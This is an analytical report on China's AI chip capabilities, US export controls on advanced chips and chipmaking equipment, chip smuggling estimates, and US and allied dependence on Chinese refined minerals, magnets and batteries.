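Serving a model is easier than training one. An operator can run separate copies of a model on different groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others take over its requests. In training, thousands of chips work on a single calculation for weeks. They have to combine their corrections to the parameters after every step, so the slowest chip delays the rest and one failure can stop the run. They also need memory for the corrections and for intermediate results. DeepSeek's announcement proves that Ascend chips can run a leading model for paying customers on a large scale, but not that thousands of them can work together throughout a long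 training run.

But using Ascend chips to run models for users helps training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia chips to train the next model. Brokers cited by CFi.CN expect Chinese companies to divide the work this way. The brokers also report that several developers consider the 950DT good enough to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, though no one has yet shown this with a finished frontier model. DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, and this work could make such a model possible.

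### The programme to replace foreign technology

Chinese companies usually date the push for self-reliance to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes this as the moment when many of them realized that a single chip or supply chain could block their progress.

China's government supports domestic chips partly by buying them. The industry ministry has added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to its official procurement list, according to ChoZan. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) links the two companies' growing market share to Beijing's pressure for self-reliance. Guaranteed orders matter because designers can improve an inferior chip only if customers use it and report its problems.

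Chipmaking tools have the same problem. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* report, describes how Huawei coordinates work on them by investing in toolmakers and persuading factories to try their machines. SMIC and Huawei are both testing an immersion DUV machine co-developed by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. The machine reportedly uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If it does use them, China still depends on a foreign supplier for parts it cannot openly buy.

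China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in July, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) finds that Chinese companies are much stronger in the tools that etch wafers and deposit films than in lithography. Quadruple patterning uses those tools heavily, so China's strength in them partly offsets its weakness in lithography.

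Chinese EUV machines are much further off. China has a prototype, but it has produced no chips. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it says has 90% Chinese parts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines use several hundred watts, and power determines how quickly a machine can expose wafers. The light source is also only one part of the machine. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to convince the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile.

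### Is self-sufficiency near?

Those who think China will soon make enough advanced chips itself point to the breadth of its progress. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites advances in design, memory and equipment, and notes that Huawei expects the Ascend 960DT in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Industry observers quoted in another *Global Times* article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Market forecasts also support their view. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and The AI Track cites a Morgan Stanley forecast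 that Chinese suppliers will meet 86% of the country's demand by 2030.

The forecast is plausible, but a high market share is weak evidence that China makes enough chips. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, domestic suppliers would have the whole market however few chips they made. The sceptics instead compare China's output with Nvidia's, and by that measure Huawei falls further behind even under the Council on Foreign Relations' generous assumptions.

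Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow and the memory shortage to ease by 2030. Each chip's weaker performance would then become the main limit, with Huawei still three to four years behind Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, so a chip three to four years behind is about four to seven times slower. China will probably be able to serve most of its own users with domestic chips well before it can match American compute, and when that happens depends more on its memory factories than on an EUV machine.

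## How do US export controls work, and have they slowed China?

US export controls have left China with much less compute and far fewer advanced chipmaking machines than its companies would otherwise have bought. The controls have held back China's models much less, partly because Chinese developers kept getting American chips. At first they bought versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and later they also rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts renting, but it is too new for anyone to measure its effect.

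### What a licence requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its control list sets technical thresholds for goods such as chips. Its Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the government considers a security risk, and sellers need a licence to supply them. Other rules apply to exports for particular purposes, such as building a supercomputer in China.

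A licence requirement can be strict or lenient, depending on the policy for granting licences. BIS refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, but it may approve applications under case-by-case review. In January 2026, the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell better chips in China by changing this policy, without changing the control list.

The controls also reach foreign factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American technology, software or equipment, as TSMC's advanced factories do. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes how BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to cover any company making chips for Huawei with American tools.

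### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

Before October 2022 the United States mostly controlled sales to named Chinese companies. But under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", companies and the armed forces share technology, so a seller often could not tell where a chip would end up. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore required licences for exports to anyone in China. The rule covered advanced AI chips and computers containing them, items for Chinese supercomputers, and machines for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make such chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for. BIS gave mainly military reasons, including China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, but also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens.

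BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Chips can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length gives a similar score either way. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

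The 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*. Connection speed matters because training needs thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*). *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the H800 a slightly modified H100. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for almost seven months. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, largely on H800s and a later legal chip, the H20.

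BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. BIS also began to count performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres), because a buyer could otherwise have matched one large chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit. The new controls covered chips scoring 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

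Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits, "perfectly straddling the line", according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*. The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP score of about 2,370. Its area is 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 was still useful because its memory was faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't count memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, and that together they had as much processing speed as about 220,000 H100s.

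The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to many countries that chips might pass through on their way to China. BIS said it would normally approve sales to those countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Some exporters seem to have doubted whether the rule still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

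### Chipmaking machines and memory

Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips China can make for itself. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align some of their rules with its own, since companies there make much of the equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more foreign-made machines, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) sets out. Previously, a foreign machine needed an American licence only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value. Now many chipmaking machines bound for China need a licence if they contain even one American chip. BIS also added 140 organisations in China or with Chinese ties to the Entity List.

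These controls are a large part of why SMIC has to do without EUV and Huawei is short of memory. They could have worked better with less warning. BIS put the 2022 rule into force almost at once and defended this by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese factories acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Chinese buyers can still get some equipment, mainly for older types of chip.

IFP reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies made by TSMC, in violation of the controls. This is the controls' largest known failure. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so these would have been enough for about a million 910Cs, more than Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Some of the TSMC dies went into older chips, but Huawei's sales over those years are still poor evidence of what SMIC could make.

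BIS responded in January 2025 by making foundries presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show that a chip isn't controlled, depending on where the chip's designer is based.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries. The Congressional Research Service describes three tiers:

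- The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips without a licence.
- Most other countries would have had quotas on total computing power, with easier access for data centres that BIS had approved.
- China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. American chip companies disliked the rule, and their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that it put quotas on a vast range of mainstream products, whatever their use (SIA, 2025). Several governments resented being placed in the middle tier.

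The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and BIS never enforced it. No general replacement followed for 18 months. BIS circulated a draft in February 2026 that would have linked very large exports to foreign investment in American data centres or to security guarantees, and reportedly withdrew it in March. Meanwhile, the government negotiated safeguards for individual buyers, such as state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and warned exporters about Chinese customers. The Congressional Research Service sees this as a shift from licensing in advance to enforcement after the fact.

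### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 BIS required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China and at first refused Nvidia's application. President Trump overturned the decision, and sales became possible again in July, but China's government then restricted imports of the chip. In November BIS reportedly refused to license a reduced version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

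The administration changed course again in December. Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The payment may be unlawful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

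BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Chips can qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit covers the H20's memory bandwidth, which TPP did not measure.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed, gigabytes a second | US policy on sales to China, early December 2026 |
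|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025; sales possible since July 2025 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
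- American customers must not have to wait longer as a result, and the work must not take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand, an arrangement known as remote access (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May that Washington might have deliberately left this option open. Renting gave the US government some view of what Chinese technology companies were doing and kept their business with American cloud providers, and Washington could threaten to end it later.

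Renting has become a major source of compute for China. The Institute for Progress forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). King (2026) wrote in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding over 60% to China's own compute, which would make rented chips close to two-fifths of the total.

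BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or with parent companies there. BIS decides these applications case by case. An operator that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies.

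"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, counting linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which at full rated speed would need about five years to train the trillion-parameter model from the first section. The limit therefore exempts small customers but is too low for frontier training at any one site. BIS also exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because it considers them a smaller threat.

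The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which would have covered more countries and limited how many chips each country could have. The new rule focuses instead on who uses the chips.

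In an unusual step, the Commerce Department announced the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The Congressional Research Service takes this as a sign of pressure from other parts of the government. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke understandings between the two presidents.

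The rule may leave a gap inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment noted before the rule came out that delivering chips to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS has few ways to control who rents them there.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

BIS can reverse its own rules, as it did over the H20, so members of Congress have tried to write some controls into law. Their vehicle is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers had moved to add three measures to it:

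- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales, but the president could change that policy at any time.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and align Dutch and Japanese rules with American ones. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes the bill as members of both parties introduced it in April.
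- The Chip Security Act concerns ways to detect chips that have gone astray, including by checking their location.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The 8 December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes all three measures. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Opponents wanted a defence bill without them. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the country's AI chip industry.

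### How much compute has China lost?

Prices are good evidence that the controls have limited supply. Smuggled Nvidia chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get the chips legally.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China, making up about a third of the country's compute. It combined two estimates. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, and adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second was based on the number of dealers in China and their typical sales. The 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much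 smuggling goes undetected. ChinaTalk published a lower estimate of 452,000, which is well within that range.

The largest prosecution accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China, and Epoch AI thinks other passages suggest that at least half of all the chips did. No court has ruled on the charges yet.

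Epoch AI's estimate of one-third and the Institute for Progress's forecast of 7% differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI counted chips inside China at the end of 2025, while the forecast is for the end of 2027 and includes rented compute in the total. If the forecast is right, about two-fifths of China's advanced compute at that point will come from renting and smuggling, so strict enforcement against both could hurt Chinese developers more than any earlier rule.

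The controls are only part of the reason for the compute gap, because American technology companies also invest far more than Chinese ones and would probably be ahead anyway. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) modelled AI chips made in 2026 to try to isolate the effect of sales. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between about seven times and almost nothing, depending on how much Chinese companies bought and how well American developers used a faster, lower-precision mode in newer chips. Assuming no smuggling overstates the controls' effect, but the results still make it likely that they account for a good part of the gap.

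The effect on models is harder to see. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. This is weak evidence against the controls, because Chinese developers never had to do without American chips. But this small gap does show that the rules as BIS wrote and enforced them between 2022 and 2026 were not enough to give American models a large lead.

### Deny the chips or sell them?

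Supporters of denying China chips think that compute will decide who leads in AI, so the United States should not supply it to its main rival. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". Supporters' main economic argument is that American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. Huawei already sells everything it can make, and IFP expects Beijing to keep buying Huawei's chips, and requiring others to buy them, even if Nvidia's are available.

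IFP also calculates that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training systems as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more money, some of which the Chinese government would probably pay. Making H200s for China would also use memory and packaging capacity that could go into newer chips for American buyers. BIS's conditions on H200 sales address the concern about capacity, but not the one about Chinese training systems.

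Supporters of chip sales to China want the country to keep relying on American technology. They predict that Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips as long as they can buy them, and that a ban would give those developers a reason to make Huawei's chips work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. The American chip industry also argues that foreign sales, which make up more than 80% of its total, pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead (SIA, 2024).

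Some evidence supports the prediction by opponents of the controls that China would replace American chips with its own. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. DeepSeek has also published code for Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for others to switch from Nvidia's.

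But selling chips might not have prevented this. In 2014, eight years before the chip controls, China's government adopted a plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip again in July 2025, China restricted them, even though its own factories could not meet demand. Beijing seems willing to give up some compute to avoid relying on American suppliers, at least when the chip on offer is weak. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect China to accept American chips only until it can replace them.

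The argument about research money is stronger for the world market than for China. The $18 billion that Nvidia earned from H20s is substantial, but the company sold $126 billion of semiconductors in 2025, when China was largely closed to its AI chips.

Supporters of denying chips to China can point to the shortage of Chinese chips. In December 2025 IFP estimated that China would make only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026, and later estimates of Huawei's output are broadly consistent with this. But IFP did not expect Huawei to release a chip matching the H200 until the end of 2027, and Huawei now plans to release that chip early that year. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, another think tank, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and attributes much of the gap to the controls. DeepSeek's tests of the Ascend 950DT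 suggest that the gap may be smaller in practice.

On balance, the evidence favours refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China for as long as China cannot make many more chips itself. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory stop Huawei from meeting that demand. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips therefore leaves China with less compute now and speeds up its chip industry only a little. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to overcome their memory shortage by 2030. If they do, Huawei could make more chips to meet the extra demand, and a ban on Nvidia sales would do more to help it grow.

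## What do the United States and its allies depend on China for?

The United States and its allies depend on China most for refined minerals and the magnets and batteries made from them. AI hardware contains small amounts of these materials, which companies could stockpile fairly cheaply. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would lose more if China cut off supplies, so China's greatest leverage over American AI policy may come from its ability to disrupt industries other than AI. Many American chip companies also earn a large part of their revenue in China.

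China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency (IEA) follows closely, with an average share of about 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). The United States imports all of its supply of 16 critical minerals, and China is a top producer of at least half of them, according to E&E News' *US increasingly dependent on importing critical minerals*.

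### What each material does

An AI processor is mostly silicon. The materials below matter more for the equipment around it, such as optical cables, power supplies, disk drives, fans and backup batteries.

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors for uses where silicon performs poorly. Gallium arsenide can turn electricity into light, so it is useful for lasers that send data along optical fibres. Gallium nitride handles high voltages with little loss, which suits it to power supplies and radar. Schnebele puts American consumption at only 19 tonnes in 2025, which would cost about $11 million at that year's import price. Between 2021 and 2024, the United States bought just 18% of its gallium metal directly from China, and more from Canada and Japan. But China makes 99% of the primary metal, so most of what those countries sold must have come originally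 from China or from recycled scrap.

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though China banned sales to the United States for most of that year. Buyers paid about 30% more per kilogram. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes that China's restrictions on gallium and germanium moved prices sharply but did not give China sustained leverage over the United States.

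Glassmakers add germanium to the core of an optical fibre to keep light from leaking out. Germanium metal goes into infrared lenses, many of them for military use, and into solar cells for satellites. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that American imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025 because of a similar Chinese ban. Imports of germanium dioxide, which fibre makers use, rose by 55%, probably because buyers stocked up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. The ban therefore seems to have hurt makers of lenses and solar cells more than it hurt makers of fibre for data centres.

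Antimony makes plastics harder to burn, including those in cables and circuit boards. It also hardens the lead in ammunition and in lead-acid batteries, which some data centres keep for backup power. *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) reports that China supplied 66% of American imports of antimony oxide from 2021 to 2024. The average price more than doubled in 2025 after China banned exports to the United States. Supply is more spread out than for the other materials here, because Russia and Tajikistan are also large producers.

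Lithium-ion batteries, another common source of backup power, have negative electrodes made of graphite. China supplied 55% of American imports of graphite battery material in the first eight months of 2025, and Indonesia supplied 31%, according to *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026). Indonesia is only partly an alternative to China, because a Chinese company recently opened a graphite plant there and Indonesia took a third of China's exports of the purified graphite that battery makers need.

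Neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths, combine with iron and boron to make very strong permanent magnets. Data centres use these magnets in the motors of hard disks and cooling fans. Small amounts of two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, stop the magnets from weakening when they get hot. Another heavy rare earth, erbium, amplifies signals in optical fibres. According to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, the 57,000 tonnes of magnets that China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres, at about 8.5 tonnes each.

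Heavy rare earths come from particularly few suppliers. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, found that all American imports of terbium compounds and metals from 2021 to 2024 came from China, and that no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities in 2025. But China does not have enough ore of its own. Myanmar mines over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, and Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, calls China's dependence on Myanmar a strategic vulnerability.

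The only good estimates of how long it would take to replace Chinese supply are for rare earths. The IEA puts the average lead time for a new mine at about eight years, and its *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* adds that new plants often have to wait several years for equipment.

| Material | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | What a substitute would take | Source |
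|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By-product of aluminium and zinc | 99% | Recovery units at existing refineries; some idle plants abroad | Schnebele |
| Germanium | By-product, mainly of zinc and coal | Largest producer; no reliable share | Recovery units at zinc smelters | Tolcin; IEA |
| Antimony | 36% | No comparable figure | New mines and smelters | Klochko |
| Graphite | About 80% of natural graphite | Over 90% | Purification plants, with equipment from a handful of suppliers | Stewart; IEA |
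| Magnet rare earths, mostly light | 60% | 91% | About eight years for a mine, several for equipment | IEA |
| Dysprosium and terbium | About 40% | Nearly all dysprosium until 2025 | The same, with a more difficult separation | IEA; Sanderson |

### Why is refining the bottleneck?

Many countries have ore, and China held 20% to 52% of world reserves of the minerals compared in USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), much less than its share of output for minerals such as gallium. In rare earths, China's share grows at each step of production. It has about half of the reserves, mines 60% of the magnet metals, refines 91% of them and makes 94% of the high-performance magnets.

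A country that mines ore without refining it still depends on other countries. According to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), the United States mined about 45,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2024 and exported 37,500 tonnes of ores and compounds. Exports fell to 14,000 tonnes in 2025, while American production of refined compounds and metals doubled to 8,900 tonnes. An Alaskan mine whose ore contains germanium likewise sends some of its ore concentrate to Canada for refining.

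Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together and react in almost the same way. A refinery dissolves them and mixes the solution with an oily liquid. One element moves into the oily liquid slightly more readily than its neighbour does. The refinery lets the two liquids settle apart and repeats the step many times. If each stage multiplies the ratio between two elements by a factor β, then going from an even mix to 99.9% purity takes

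number of stages = ln 999 ÷ ln β

Ten stages are enough with a factor of 2, but the refinery needs about 73 with a factor of 1.1. These are ideal figures for a single pair of elements. A real plant has to separate many elements at once, and Sanderson writes that the whole process can involve hundreds of stages. According to the IEA, heavy rare earths can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones.

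Building refineries elsewhere is also financially risky. The IEA's 2026 survey found that refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. The market for magnet rare earths is worth only about $6.4 billion a year, so a few new plants could lower prices enough to make themselves unprofitable. Half of a rare earth refinery's output is cheap cerium and lanthanum, which it also has to sell. New plants are hard to finance because investors want customers under contract first, and customers want to test the product before they sign.

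Producers recover gallium mainly from the ore that the aluminium industry processes, so a higher gallium price does little to increase supply unless aluminium companies install the equipment to extract it. Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia have about 100 tonnes of idle annual capacity, five times American consumption. Several of those countries stopped production about a decade ago, so it is unclear how quickly their plants could restart.

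Western and Japanese companies know how to make magnets, but Japan's share of the world's high-performance magnet production has fallen from nearly half in 2005 to about 5%. China built up its industry with cheap energy, land and research grants, and its many magnet factories gave refiners a large and steady market. Rebuilding the industry elsewhere now takes expertise and equipment as well as money. Sanderson reports that companies outside China have lost expertise in making alloys, processing powders and large-scale manufacturing. For one important method of strengthening magnets, the IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, with prices reportedly more than ten times higher. China has also restricted exports of much of the technology since December 2023.

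### Batteries, circuit boards and transformers

China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. American companies can build battery factories at home, but they would still need Chinese materials and often Chinese machines. China announced export controls on both in October 2025. The IEA calculates that a complete halt in trade in battery-grade graphite, which forms one of a battery's two electrodes, would put over $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk. New mines alone will not end this dependence on China, because companies elsewhere plan to make only enough cathode material, which forms the other electrode, to use about a third of the lithium their mines could supply.

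China also makes more than half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold chips and carry signals between them. Trade statistics don't show much of this dependence because they record where a company assembled the finished product. Taiwanese companies assemble many of American data centres' AI servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico, but those servers can contain Chinese boards, cables, connectors and fans. Johnston makes the same point about rare earths, many of which enter the United States inside finished goods. Sanderson thinks complete decoupling is impossible because companies cannot easily tell which of their imports contain Chinese rare earths.

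Transformers convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages data centres use. The United States imports most of its large transformers, but Mexico and South Korea are major suppliers, so American buyers depend less on China for transformers than for batteries or circuit boards. A ban on Chinese transformers would still make new data centres wait longer for power, because other manufacturers already have large backlogs of orders. Copper makes up about 10–15% of the price of a transformer, and China has half of the world's copper-smelting capacity.

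### Chinese customers

American chip companies also depend on China as a market. In 2024, China accounted for about 29% of Intel's revenue and 24% of AMD's. It accounted for around 40% of revenue at the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research in their 2024 financial years. Some of the chips go into phones and computers that Chinese factories export, so these figures overstate China's own demand. Tighter controls and Chinese competition have probably reduced the shares since.

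Losing sales to China would leave American companies with less money for research, but it would not halt production in the United States as a shortage of magnets can. The risk of losing these sales also gives companies a reason to lobby against export controls. The designers of AI chips can bear the loss most easily, because demand from other buyers exceeds what they can supply. Toolmakers are more exposed, because Chinese factories have been among the largest buyers of machines for making older types of chips.

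### Cars and weapons

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of annual sales outside China would be affected if China enforced its October 2025 rare earth controls, which it has suspended, and refused every licence. More than $1.5 trillion of those sales are in the United States. Cars make up over 40% of the American total, or at least $600 billion, while data-centre servers and defence each account for about 15%, or roughly $225 billion. The agency used magnet demand to work out how many units companies sell outside China of 24 types of product that contain rare earth magnets, then multiplied those numbers by the products' prices.

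These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. They include the full price of a car that can't be built for lack of less than a kilogram of magnets, and they don't account for stocks or substitutes. But they leave out services that depend on the products, such as cloud computing. The IEA thinks including those would make the losses several times larger.

A milder disruption came in April and May 2025, when Chinese magnet exports fell sharply after Beijing began to require licences for seven rare earths. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily closed factories. Sanderson found that the controls hardly reduced China's magnet exports over the full year, and that British companies suffered mainly from delays. A delay of weeks was therefore enough to stop assembly lines. Price was a minor problem by comparison, since tripling rare earth prices would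 add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Weapons manufacturers need smaller amounts of these materials but have fewer alternatives. Samarium magnets help steer missiles, and yttrium protects the hot parts of jet engines. Gallium has no effective substitute in many military chips. According to Sanderson, one of the two main goals of China's rare earth policy is to restrict foreign military use.

Data centres are less vulnerable to a magnet shortage than car factories. If American companies built 100 AI data centres in a year, they would need about 850 tonnes of magnets, or 1.5% of what China exported in 2025. Japanese and other suppliers might cover that, and companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres can afford to outbid other buyers. The car industry needs far more magnets and employs workers across many states, so a shutdown would quickly become a political problem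 for any president. For these reasons, the indirect dependence probably matters more today. The difference may shrink as data centres become a larger part of the economy, because a shortage of servers would also disrupt the many businesses that rely on them.

### Can other countries replace Chinese supply?

Companies outside China are adding rare earth mines and refineries. Gupta (2026) collected analysts' forecasts for several of them, and the IEA estimated their output in 2035. Both sets of figures cover all rare earths, but Gupta's are for the weight of the oxides, while the IEA's include only the weight of the rare earths in those oxides.

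| Company and site | Planned capacity and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Mountain Pass (United States) | Mined about 51,000 tonnes in 2025; refinery to add 5,250 tonnes by 2035 | Gupta; IEA |
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | 12,000 tonnes in 2025, 16,000 in 2026; refinery to add 17,200 tonnes by 2035 | Gupta; IEA |
| Iluka, Eneabba (Australia) | Starts in 2027 with about 5,000 tonnes; 13,000 in 2028 | Gupta |
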